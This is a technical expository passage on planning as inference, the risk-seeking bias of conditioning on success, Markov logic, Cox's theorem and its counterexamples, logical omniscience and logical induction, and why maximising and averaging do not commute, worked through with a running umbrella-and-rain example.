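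Restricting the set of distributions gives variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. It searches a set of simple distributions for the one with the highest free energy. By the third step of the proof, with β = 1, a distribution's free energy falls short of the unrestricted maximum by exactly its divergence from the true posterior, so raising the free energy always reduces that divergence. Optimisation methods can therefore be used for inference, though finding the best distribution in the restricted set can still be difficult.

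### Planning as inference

Conversely, choosing actions can be treated as computing probabilities. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities. The planner assumes that it will reach the goal within a given number of steps, then computes how probable each action is under that assumption. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, proposed that the brain might plan in a similar way, by assuming that reward will come and working backwards to the behaviour that makes this most plausible.

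Planning as inference appeals to cognitive scientists partly because one kind of computation would serve both vision and planning. Vision already looks like inference from effects (the image) back to causes (the scene). Botvinick and Toussaint offered suggestive evidence from a neural network that planned by inference. Its units responded much like individual neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex and striatum of monkeys making choices. But Botvinick and Toussaint said that most of the work was still theoretical, and that the field needed predictions that would distinguish planning as inference from rival theories.

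When rewards vary in size, the planner needs a "success" variable whose probability depends on the reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the standard tutorial, makes the probability of success proportional to exp(reward), or to exp(β × reward) with an explicit inverse temperature β. The exponential is useful because rewards add up over the steps of a plan, and it turns their sum into a product with one factor per step. The planner can then use the distributive law to save work, with the same backward pass as in the four-day weather chain.

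The method works well when the agent's actions fully determine what happens. If the person knows the day will be dry, the payoffs are −5 with the umbrella and 0 without it. Conditioning on success at β = 0.1 then gives the umbrella a probability of 0.378, the same value as under the free energy formula. The action sequence with the highest reward is the most probable, and in the limit of infinite β the planner always picks it.

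### Why conditioning on success is too optimistic

Now let the weather be uncertain again. At β = 0.1, scale the success probabilities so that the best world, with rain and an umbrella, has probability 1. They are then 1 for that world, 0.223 for a dry day with the umbrella, 0.368 for a dry day without it, and about 0.00002 for a soaking. Averaging over the weather:

- Umbrella: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.223 = 0.301
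- No umbrella: 0.1 × 0.00002 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331

If taking and leaving the umbrella are equally likely beforehand, the probability of taking it, given success, is 0.301/(0.301 + 0.331) = 0.476. This favours leaving it at home, although doing so lowers expected utility by 6.5 units.

The mistake is that conditioning on success changes beliefs about the weather as well as the action. Given success without an umbrella, the probability of rain drops from 10% to about 5 in a million. Given success with one, it rises to 33%, because an umbrella has its highest payoff in rain. The planner therefore judges each action under weather that favours it, and expects an average payoff of almost 0. If it then takes the umbrella with probability 0.476, the real average is −6.91, slightly worse than deciding by coin toss.

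Levine describes the resulting behaviour as optimistic and risk-seeking. Conditioning scores an action by (1/β) log of the average of exp(β*U*), whereas an expected-utility maximiser uses the average of *U*. The score is never below that average, and for small β it exceeds it by roughly β/2 times the variance of the payoff. That variance is 900 without the umbrella and about 20 with it, so conditioning raises the score of going without it much more.

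Raising β does not reliably fix this. Conditioning favours the wrong action when β lies between about 0.03 and 0.16, and at β = 1 it selects the umbrella with probability 0.9996. But at high β, conditioning favours whichever action can lead to the highest payoff, however improbable that payoff is, and here that happens to be taking the umbrella. If carrying the umbrella in the rain paid −1 instead of 10, taking it would have an expected utility of −4.6, still far better than the −10 for leaving it, yet conditioning at β = 1 would select it less than 5% of the time.

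The error requires the exponential as well as conditioning. If the probability of success instead rises linearly with utility, from 0 for the soaking to 1 for the best world, the average success probabilities are 0.877 with the umbrella and 0.818 without it, in the same order as the expected utilities. One round of conditioning moves the umbrella's probability only from 0.5 to 0.517. But if the planner uses each result as the prior for the next round, the probability reaches 0.67 after ten rounds and 0.999 after a hundred. In Botvinick and Toussaint's account, the agent also repeats the inference, revising its policy each time until it settles on a plan. A drawback of the linear form is that the probability of success no longer splits into one factor per step. Restoring that structure requires an extra variable that selects which reward to count.

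### Holding the weather fixed

The more common repair keeps the exponential and uses the variational formula. Conditioning on success is the same as maximising free energy over all joint distributions of action and weather. With the original payoffs and β = 0.1, this maximum is −1.52. No way of choosing can do better than −3.5 on average, so the planner overestimates what it can achieve. The overestimate arises because the maximisation can shift the probability of rain with only a modest divergence penalty.

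Levine therefore allows the planner to change only the distribution over actions, while the weather keeps its true probabilities. The divergence for the weather is then zero, and utilities are averaged in the ordinary way. The best choice is again to take the umbrella with probability 0.657, which gives a free energy of −6.23. In problems with many steps, the resulting objective is expected reward plus a bonus for the randomness of the policy, measured by its entropy. Researchers call this approach maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

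This is still variational inference with a restricted set of distributions. Variational inference normally restricts the set because the exact posterior is too hard to compute, whereas here the exact posterior is easy to compute but is the answer to the wrong question. Levine concedes that the fix is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying", since it gives up the simple method of writing down a model and conditioning.

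*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) restores some of that simplicity by having the planner infer a complete policy, a rule that fixes an action for every state. Each policy has probability proportional to exp(expected return). This averages over chance before taking the exponential, so the optimism does not arise. For a single decision, as in the umbrella problem, the result agrees with the maximum-entropy answer.

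Inference over policies and maximum-entropy learning give different results when the agent can return to a state. In one of Tolpin's examples, one action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and has an even chance of leading back to the start. Inference over policies chooses the rewarding action with probability 0.73. Maximum-entropy learning chooses it with probability 0.55, because each return to the start is another chance to collect a bonus for randomness, which has no value to someone who wants only the reward.

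The algorithm can reintroduce the earlier error. Tolpin estimates the distribution over policies by simulating several candidates at once and favouring those that do well. If the random events differ between candidates, one can be favoured because its simulation was lucky. In a small slippery grid with a swamp beside the direct route to the goal, giving each candidate its own random slips often produced the risky direct route. When all the candidates faced the same slips, the method mostly chose the safe detour.

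### Which inference is planning?

The phrase "planning as inference" covers several different calculations. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare them by writing each as a free energy problem with the same reward and probability terms. The calculations differ only in which variables get an entropy bonus. Each calculation in effect sums over the variables that get the bonus and maximises over the rest.

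- Marginal inference sums over everything, actions and chance outcomes alike.
- MAP inference (for maximum a posteriori) maximises over everything, and so finds the single most probable course of events.
- Marginal MAP sums over chance outcomes and finds the best actions, but fixes all of them in advance.
- Planning sums over chance outcomes and maximises over actions, and each action may depend on the state reached so far.

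MAP inference, marginal MAP and planning give the same value when nothing is random. The values generally differ under uncertainty, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the value from MAP inference is at most that from marginal MAP, which is at most that from planning. Marginal MAP can do worse than planning because it fixes all the actions in advance, so they cannot depend on what happens. It is also much harder to compute, even in simple chains where planning is easy.

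They turned the planning version into an algorithm called value belief propagation, which is approximate in large problems and reduces to a standard exact method in small ones. On 5,000 small random problems, it beat every other type of inference, including exact versions, when outcomes were highly uncertain. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the type of inference then matters little but value belief propagation still has approximation error. Results on six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition fit this pattern. The algorithm clearly outperformed the strongest marginal-MAP planner on the two sets with substantial randomness and was competitive on the other four.

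This "planning inference" does not by itself remove the optimism. Its objective still averages exponentials, with a risk parameter λ in place of β. At λ = 0.1, its best score for the umbrella problem is −1.05, which it gets by leaving the umbrella at home. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues state that positive λ means risk-seeking, and that ordinary expected reward returns only as λ goes to zero, where the problem becomes a linear program. Later descriptions can be less precise. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the change of entropy terms as essentially turning inference into expected-reward maximisation. For positive λ, that is true only if the planner's beliefs about chance events also stay at their true values.

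### Unknown payoffs and the value of finding out

In the umbrella problem, the person knows the chance of rain and all four payoffs. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn the probabilities and payoffs by acting, and the repaired formula has a different weakness. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this weakness with a small problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly among *N* actions. One action pays 1, another pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the rest pay 0.999. The agent considers 2 and −2 equally likely.

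The agent should try the unknown action once. If the reward is 2, it should keep taking that action. If the reward is −2, it has lost 3 units compared with the safe choice and never needs to try the action again. The average loss, compared with an agent that knew the rewards from the start, is 1.5. But a rule that weights actions by exp(β × expected reward) rarely tries the unknown action, because that action's expected reward is 0. With ten actions and β = 1, the rule tries it about 4% of the time, and less often with a higher β. This rule's average loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

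O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that the framework leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's own ignorance and can be reduced by learning. They propose K-learning, which scores an action by (1/β) log of the average of exp(β × value), with the average taken over what the agent does not know. This is the same optimistic formula that led to leaving the umbrella at home in the earlier example. At β = 1, K-learning values the unknown action at 1.33 instead of 0, and the agent tries it about 13% of the time. As β grows, the agent tries the action almost at once.

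The formula can be a mistake in one problem and a remedy in the other because the two problems involve different kinds of uncertainty. Leaving the umbrella at home doesn't change the chance of rain tomorrow, so the agent gains nothing by hoping for sun. An unknown payoff, however, is fixed and one trial reveals it, so optimism leads the agent to an experiment whose result it can use from then on. A designer who recasts planning as inference therefore has to specify which uncertainties the agent can resolve, because the probabilities alone don't contain that information.

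In the small problem, K-learning's average loss was at most 2.2, however many actions there were. In a harder test, an agent crosses a grid and finds a reward only by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Standard "soft" learning needed steeply more time as the grid grew, while K-learning still worked on large grids, as did Thompson sampling, an older method that acts on a randomly drawn guess about the world. O'Donoghue had introduced K-learning himself. The tests isolate exploration, and O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that the methods they criticise can work extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

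*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) combines the two lines of criticism. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents act both to get what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The paper starts from the planning objective of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues and adds entropy terms that reward informative observations. In one of its three test environments, an agent can collect rocks of unknown quality, check a rock from a distance with a noisy sensor, or leave for a reward of 1. The full method checked the rocks and earned an average of 4.01 over 1,000 episodes, while every method it was compared with went straight to the exit and earned 1.00.

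The terms that turn inference into planning contributed little in these experiments. In a cave with hidden pits, they raised the success rate from 1.2% to 5.5%, while the full method reached 40.7%. On a frozen lake with hidden holes, the success rate was 51.9% without them and 54.5% with them, a difference within the margin of error, while the full method reached 95.9%.

An ideal expected-reward maximiser would check the rocks even without a separate drive to seek information, because it would foresee that a good reading leads to a profitable choice later. The simpler planners in the comparison couldn't foresee this because they held their beliefs about the rocks fixed while planning. The information bonus makes up for that shortcut. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out more generally that learning to act was already an inference problem over the agent's future actions and observations, but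 that the tree of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The bonus is much easier to compute, but Nuijten and colleagues' method loses the usual guarantees of convergence and has to be tuned by hand for each environment.

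## Logical deduction as a limit of probability

Probability turns into maximisation as the inverse temperature goes to infinity. It turns into logic when every probability goes to 0 or 1.

A statement φ entails a statement ψ when ψ is true in every world where φ is true. We can therefore test for entailment by counting the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false, since φ entails ψ exactly when that count is 0. In the umbrella problem, the count is 0 for staying dry in the rain without an umbrella, so it follows that there is an umbrella. If φ leaves out the rain, the count is 1 and this doesn't follow.

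Conditional probability agrees with logical deduction if every possible world has some probability. In that case, a satisfiable φ entails ψ exactly when ψ has probability 1 given φ. If some worlds have probability 0, this test also accepts inferences that aren't logically valid. In a desert where it never rains, "no rain" has probability 1 given anything, though it doesn't follow logically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out the standard remedy, which is to accept an argument if every distribution that gives its premises probability 1 also gives its conclusion probability 1. The arguments accepted this way are exactly the valid arguments of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

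When every probability is 0 or 1, the rules of probability reduce to truth tables. "Not" swaps the two values, and "A and B" has probability 1 only if A and B both do. Between 0 and 1, the probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B", which also depends on how far A and B overlap. In one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, but "heads and heads" has probability 0.5 and "heads and tails" has probability 0.

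### Markov logic

*Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) describes a representation that makes this limit explicit by attaching a weight to each logical rule. The probability of a world is proportional to exp(the total weight of the rules it satisfies), where a general rule counts once for every case in which it holds. Breaking a rule makes a world less probable without making it impossible.

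Suppose the only rule is "if it rains, the person has an umbrella", with weight *w*, and ignore the forecast. The three worlds that satisfy the rule each have weight e^*w*, and the world with rain and no umbrella has weight 1. The probability of an umbrella given rain is 1/(1 + e^−*w*). The probability is 0.5 when *w* is 0, 0.73 when it is 1 and 0.993 when it is 5.

Richardson and Domingos proved the general result for any consistent set of rules that all have weight *w*. A world that breaks a rule is at most e^−*w* times as probable as a world that breaks none. As *w* grows, the probabilities approach a uniform distribution over the worlds that satisfy every rule, and the rules entail a statement exactly when its probability tends to 1. The weight acts as an inverse temperature, and the number of satisfied rules acts as the utility.

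Finite weights are useful because most rules have exceptions. For a test, four volunteers wrote rules about a university computer science department, such as "each student has at most one adviser". Their combined 96 rules were inconsistent. Classical logic derives every statement from a contradiction, so to get answers from logic alone, Richardson and Domingos had to look at the worlds that satisfied as many rule instances as possible. In Markov logic, conflicting rules shift the probabilities in different directions.

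Markov logic originally required a finite number of objects. Singla and Domingos (2012), in *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains*, extended it to infinitely many, provided that each basic fact interacts directly with only finitely many others. *Recursive Random Fields* addresses an asymmetry in how the rules soften, which disappears only at infinite weight. "Every professor teaches" splits into one soft rule per professor, so a world with one exception is more probable than a world with fifty. "Some professor teaches" stays a single rule that is either true or false, so it does not make a world where fifty professors teach more probable than a world where only one does.

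### Cox's argument that probability extends logic

Markov logic takes probability for granted. The physicist Richard Cox tried in 1946 to derive it, by arguing that anyone who extends logic to uncertain statements must end up with the probability calculus. E. T. Jaynes, also a physicist, built a philosophy of statistics on this result and called the rules of probability "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference". The argument has five premises:

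1. Belief in a proposition, given some information, is a single real number.
2. Logically equivalent propositions get the same number.
3. Belief in not-A depends only on belief in A.
4. Belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and on belief in B given A. Call the function that combines them *F*.
5. The functions in premises 3 and 4 are smooth, meaning that one can differentiate them twice.

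It follows that some rescaling turns the beliefs into probabilities. The rescaling accounts for differences in notation, such as writing a probability of 0.1 as odds of 1 to 9.

The proof compares two ways to build up belief in "A and B and C". One can combine the first two beliefs and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. The results must agree, so *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)) = *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*), which means that *F* is associative. Cox showed that a smooth associative function becomes multiplication after a suitable change of scale. In the earlier example of the dark clouds, rain has probability 0.1 and clouds given rain have probability 0.8, so the two together have probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Premise 3 then leads to the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.

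Critics have attacked most of the premises. Premise 1 means that any two beliefs are comparable in strength, which some theories of uncertainty deny. Premise 2 assumes classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. Only Premise 5, the smoothness premise, excludes the rule that belief in "A and B" is the smaller of the two numbers. The first four premises can all hold under this rule, but no rescaling gives probabilities.

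Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, found a gap that smoothness does not close. A finite problem contains finitely many belief values, so the argument from two ways of combining shows that *F* is associative only at some of those values. Halpern's counterexample has twelve worlds in four groups of three. In each group, belief in the first world given the first two combines with belief in the first two given all three, and the result is belief in the first world given all three. Each group therefore fixes one value of *F*:

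| Relative weights in the group | Value of *F* |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | *F*(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | *F*(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | *F*(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | *F*(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

Ordinary probability would give 3/19 in the last row. Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from the first world of that group to the second, but only when the available information leaves every world in the group possible. Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 then gives either 3/19 or (3 − δ)/19, depending on which pair is combined first, so *F* is not associative. No chain of propositions in the problem uses these three values in sequence, so the beliefs never conflict. They satisfy all five premises but cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

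In a follow-up note, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern corrected one criticism of Cox, who had in fact noticed that *F* must be associative for all values and had assumed it. The proof then works, but it relies on a stronger premise. It also needs a complicated equation for negation to hold for all values, including values that no belief in the problem takes, and Halpern did not find that equation natural.

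Another repair, by Jeff Paris (1994), requires the belief values to come arbitrarily close to every possible combination, which takes infinitely many propositions. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that this excludes the roll of a pair of dice. They instead require that the rules still work when one imagines the same event happening again. Halpern suggests applying the same *F* to a large family of finite problems, or adding an endless supply of coin tosses to the original problem.

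Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops the real numbers and the function *F* altogether. He asks only that an extended logic keep four features of ordinary logic:

- Equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol changes nothing else.
- Irrelevant information changes nothing.
- If A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

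From these he proves that the plausibility of A given X must behave as the fraction of worlds satisfying X that also satisfy A. Given only that the person stays dry, the umbrella has probability 2/3.

This is the cleanest version of the argument, and it ties probability directly to the model counts of the Boolean and counting semirings. It also shows that logic can determine the form of the calculus, but that everything one knows about the weather must come from the premises. With no premises, the probability of rain is 1/2. For it to be 0.1, the premises must describe something like ten mutually exclusive cases, with rain in one of them. If each day has its own symbol and no premise connects the days, a thousand rainy days in a row leave the probability of rain tomorrow at 1/2. Rudolf Carnap, who spent years looking for a logical definition of probability, had explicitly rejected this way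 of assigning it.

Halpern did not think the gap was a reason to abandon probability, which has other justifications. He guessed that beliefs satisfying Cox's premises are always close to probabilities in some sense. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still makes the stronger claim, crediting Cox with proving that, under "certain natural assumptions", probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths.

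### Quantifiers and proof

Even a flawless version of Cox's theorem covers only propositional logic, an objection David Chapman makes in Meaningness' *Probability theory does not extend logic*. Propositional logic ignores the internal structure of simple statements. It represents "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" as two unrelated letters, so it can't derive "Socrates is mortal" from them. That takes predicate logic, which has names for objects, relations between them, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

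One of Chapman's examples is the rule that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests suggest that Arthur is Edward's father, that Harold is Edward's father, and that Arthur and Harold are different individuals. Confidence in the rule should fall. But the probability calculus doesn't represent the internal structure of these statements, so it can't by itself show that they conflict with the rule. Predicate logic can, and scientists who think they are using only probability often rely on it without noticing.

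Chapman is right about the theorem, but it doesn't rule out probabilities for quantified statements. First-order probability logics, which Bacchus and Halpern developed around 1990, add a probabilistic quantifier. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a vase holds five black marbles and four white ones. The quantifier can be used to express that a randomly chosen marble is black with probability 5/9, or that two draws with replacement give black and then white with probability 20/81. A conditional version of the quantifier can express "more than 75% of birds fly" in a world that also contains things other than birds.

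Another approach assigns probabilities to the sentences themselves. Gaifman and Snir (1982) did this in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* for languages that can express arithmetic. A natural condition is that the probability of "it rains every day" is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that it rains on each of the first *n* days. If the days are independent and each has a 90% chance of rain, that limit is 0, and no run of rainy days could raise it. A reasoner who wants to learn general laws therefore has to start with a distribution that gives those laws positive probability. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that suitable distributions exist for higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties. These distributions reduce to deduction at probabilities 0 and 1, and they allow evidence to confirm universal statements.

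These replies answer the objection about what probability can express, but they don't supply a method of proof. In ordinary predicate logic, a systematic search will eventually confirm any valid inference, although it may run forever on an invalid one. For first-order probability logics in general, no search is guaranteed to confirm every valid inference. In all of these systems, logic determines the possible worlds and which sentences hold in them, and probability only assigns weights to those worlds.

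### Why high probability does not behave like certainty

A deduction from certain premises stays certain however long it is, but uncertainty can accumulate when the premises are only highly probable. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore cannot exceed the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. Patrick Suppes established this bound in 1966, and Ernest Adams developed it into a logic.

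With fifty premises, each with probability 0.99, the uncertainties sum to 0.5, so the bound guarantees only that the conclusion has probability at least 0.5. A lottery with 100 tickets and one winner reaches this bound. Each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, and the chance that the first fifty all lose is 0.5. If the premises were independent, that chance would be 0.605. With all 100 tickets, each premise has probability 0.99, but the conclusion that they all lose has probability 0. Someone who accepts as true every statement that is at least 99% probable, and then applies logic, will therefore wrongly conclude that no ticket wins.

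The bound can be too high when premises back each other up. In 1975 Adams and Levine refined it by weighting each premise by how much the argument depends on it. Suppose the conclusion is "p and (q or r)", and the premises are p with uncertainty 1/11, q and r with 2/11 each, and an irrelevant s with 4/11. The simple sum is 9/11. The refined bound is 3/11, because s gets no weight and q and r get half weight, since the conclusion needs only one of them. Redundant premises slow the growth of uncertainty, but in a long chain where every premise is necessary, the refined bound is the same as the simple sum.

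For any single valid argument, the conclusion's probability still approaches 1 as the probabilities of the premises do. With *n* premises, the conclusion is at least 99% probable if each premise has uncertainty below 0.01/*n*. But no threshold short of certainty works for every argument, since with a thousand premises each one needs a probability of 0.99999. Markov logic has the same problem. If a hundred separate facts are each backed by their own rule of weight 5, each fact has probability 0.993, but the probability that all of them are true is 0.51. A system that is nearly logical on short arguments may therefore be unreliable on long ones.

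### Logical omniscience and the digits of π

The limit creates a worse problem for any reasoner that takes time to think. A coherent agent, whose beliefs obey the probability axioms, must give probability 1 to every logical truth and equal probabilities to logically equivalent statements. If it takes the axioms of arithmetic as given, it must also give probability 1 to every theorem that follows from them. This requirement is called logical omniscience.

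The definition of π settles whether its trillionth decimal digit is 7, so a coherent agent gives that statement probability 1 or 0. A person who hasn't looked up or computed the digit would sensibly say 0.1, and would pay about 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, even though a probability of 0.1 is incoherent here.

Hacking (1967), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, used a bet of this kind to argue against the theory. The theory would require the person to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed that people need only give probability 1 to the logical truths they know to be true. Knowing "p" and "if p then q" doesn't guarantee knowing "q", since the person may never have put the two together. Giving each possible digit a probability of 0.1 is then reasonable until someone does the calculation.

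Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* applies the same idea to science. Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity explains a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. A logically omniscient physicist would have learned nothing, since the data were old and the implication was a matter of logic. Garber assigns a probability to the statement "this theory implies that evidence", so discovering the implication can change beliefs.

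Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal represents the reasoner's limits explicitly, as a limited stock of sentences. The agent assigns probabilities to these sentences and has to respect only the implications it can derive within the stock. A proof that uses sentences outside the stock doesn't constrain the agent's probabilities, and enlarging the stock makes the constraints stricter. Both proposals describe what a bounded reasoner may believe at a given moment, but they offer less guidance about which probabilities are good or how they should change as the reasoner keeps thinking.

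### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses the second question with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A separate program proves a few more theorems each day. Traders are programs that use the prices to decide what to buy and sell. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

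A reasoner meets the criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Suppose its prices for a sentence and its negation repeatedly add up to $1.10. A trader can sell one share of each, pay out exactly $1 whichever is true, and keep 10 cents. Repeating this forever would bring unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually correct the mispricing.

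Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so a market that paid out only on proof would price provability instead of truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems proved so far true. Even for an undecidable sentence, the prices of the sentence and its negation must therefore approach a sum of $1.

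Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this one criterion that the prices are coherent in the limit. The price of every theorem approaches $1, and if one sentence implies another, the first ends up priced no higher than the second. If an efficient program can generate an endless series of provable sentences, the reasoner learns to price them near $1 promptly, even when the theorem prover takes far longer to find the proofs. If each digit in an endless series of digits of π is too remote for any trader to compute in time, and no trader can find a pattern in them, the price of "this digit is 7" tends to 10 cents, which is the answer the sensible bettor gave.

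The guarantees apply to infinite sequences and do not specify a time by which they must hold. A trader can make only a finite profit from any finite number of bad prices, so the criterion does not constrain the price of the trillionth digit on any particular day before the theorem prover determines that digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm, but its purpose is to show that logical inductors exist. Each day it simulates a growing list of possible traders, caps their losses, and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined trades cannot make more than a negligible profit. Just 100 sentences priced to the nearest cent have about 10^200 combinations of prices. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) also uses computationally limited traders to model fair bets on unproved statements, and concludes that some subjectivity in the odds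 is unavoidable.

A logical inductor becomes coherent only in the limit of infinitely many days, and for arithmetic no algorithm could avoid this. A program that always finished, giving every theorem probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0, would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. In a finite problem such as the umbrella, a program can be coherent by checking every world, but this is practical only when there are few variables. In general, therefore, only a reasoner with unlimited computation can make its probabilities agree exactly with logic. Any other reasoner has to decide which deductions are worth making before it bets, and the axioms of probability don't account for the computation a deduction takes.

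## Why maximising and averaging cannot change places

A decision under uncertainty requires two operations, each of which can serve as the addition of a semiring. In the umbrella problem, they are a probability-weighted sum over the weather and a maximum over the two actions. A semiring has only one addition, so it cannot supply both, and the answer depends on which operation comes first.

Averaging first gives −3.5 with the umbrella and −10 without it, so the maximum is −3.5. If we take the maximum first, the better payoff is 10 in rain (with the umbrella) and 0 on a dry day (without it), and their average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

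### Acting before or after the weather is known

The best possible average is −3.5 for a person who has to choose before knowing the weather, and 1 for a person who learns the weather and then chooses. The difference of 4.5 is the value of knowing the weather before choosing, so nobody should give up more than 4.5 units of satisfaction for a perfect forecast.

The gap can never be negative. If *f*(*a*, *w*) is the payoff of action *a* in weather *w*, and *p*(*w*) is the probability of that weather, then:

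> max over *a* of Σ *p*(*w*) *f*(*a*, *w*) ≤ Σ *p*(*w*) × (max over *a* of *f*(*a*, *w*))

For any action, including the one that is best on average, each term in the left-hand sum is at most the matching term on the right, so the left-hand sum is at most the right-hand sum. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best in every kind of weather that can occur, in which case a forecast cannot improve the choice.

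Partial information gives a value in between. Suppose the person looks at the sky before choosing, and dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones, as before. When there are clouds, taking the umbrella is better, and these mornings contribute 0.08 × 10 + 0.18 × (−5) = −0.1 to the average. When the sky is clear, the chance of rain is only 2.7%, so leaving the umbrella is better, and these mornings contribute 0.02 × (−100) = −2. The total is −2.1, so looking at the sky is worth 1.4. The calculation sums over the weather, then maximises over the actions, then sums over the sky. The sum over a variable belongs outside the maximum if the agent knows that variable when it acts, and inside otherwise.

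One can always move the maximum outside the average by choosing among rules instead of actions. "Take the umbrella if and only if it is raining" is a rule, and its average payoff is 1. The drawback is the number of rules, since an agent that sees ten yes-or-no signals before making one yes-or-no choice has 2^1024 to choose from.

Some problems call for optimising before averaging. In *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026) study logic programs in which some facts are uncertain and some constraints are only preferences. For each combination of facts, they find the solutions that violate the preferences least. The total probability of the combinations in which a statement holds in every best solution is a lower bound on the statement's probability. The total for those in which it holds in at least one best solution is an upper bound. Optimising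 first is right if whoever does the optimising already knows the facts.

### A maximum inside the circuit

Computing the expected utility of a single action requires only one semiring, the expectation semiring, whose elements are the pairs from the earlier umbrella calculation. Its multiplication, (*p*, *u*) ⊗ (*q*, *v*) = (*pq*, *pv* + *qu*), multiplies probabilities and adds rewards. If the second number in each pair is written as a probability times a reward, the product of (*p*, *pr*) and (*q*, *qs*) is (*pq*, *pq*(*r* + *s*)).

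Cho and colleagues give each reward its own true-or-false variable, which avoids the need for weights on whole worlds. Rain has weight (0.1, 0) and no rain has weight (0.9, 0). The reward variables for the umbrella have weights (1, 10) and (1, −5) when true, and (1, 0), the semiring's one, when false. The formula for taking the umbrella makes the first reward true exactly when it rains and the second exactly when it doesn't. The count is then:

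- Rain: (0.1, 0) ⊗ (1, 10) = (0.1, 1)
- No rain: (0.9, 0) ⊗ (1, −5) = (0.9, −4.5)
- Sum: (1, −3.5)

The same method gives (1, −10) for leaving the umbrella at home. With many decisions, compiling a separate formula for each policy repeats a lot of work. Compiling one circuit that includes the decisions avoids this repetition, but taking a maximum wherever the circuit branches on a decision can give the wrong answer.

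The circuits here are binary decision diagrams, which test the variables one at a time in a fixed order and share repeated parts. Evaluation starts at the bottom, so if the diagram tests the weather first and the umbrella second, evaluation reaches the umbrella first. It takes the better of 10 and −100 in the rainy branch and the better of −5 and 0 in the dry branch, then averages over the weather. The result is (1, 1), the value for someone who already knows the weather.

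Kimmig and colleagues proved that one kind of circuit works for every commutative semiring, but this result assumes that every "or" becomes the same addition. The order of additions makes no difference within one semiring, but it matters when there are two different additions, and neither semiring determines which should come last. So each mode of reasoning fits the shared algebra on its own, but combining modes requires further structure.

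Program operations that can change places are easier to combine. *Denotational semantics for languages for inference* (Matache, Moss and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard product of two semirings, the tensor, that suits them. For example, combining fair two-way choices with fair three-way choices gives the same language as having a six-sided die. If a language let "choose an action" and "draw the weather" change places in this way, it would have to treat −3.5 and 1 as equal.

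### Two semirings side by side

Belle and De Raedt's proposed combination uses pairs as values, with a separate addition operation for each component. For the four umbrella worlds, pairing the maximum payoff with the probability-weighted sum of payoffs gives (10, −13.5). The second number adds the expected utilities of two actions that nobody can take at once. Choosing between the actions requires computing a sum for each one and then taking the maximum of those sums, but here the maximum and the sum are computed independently.

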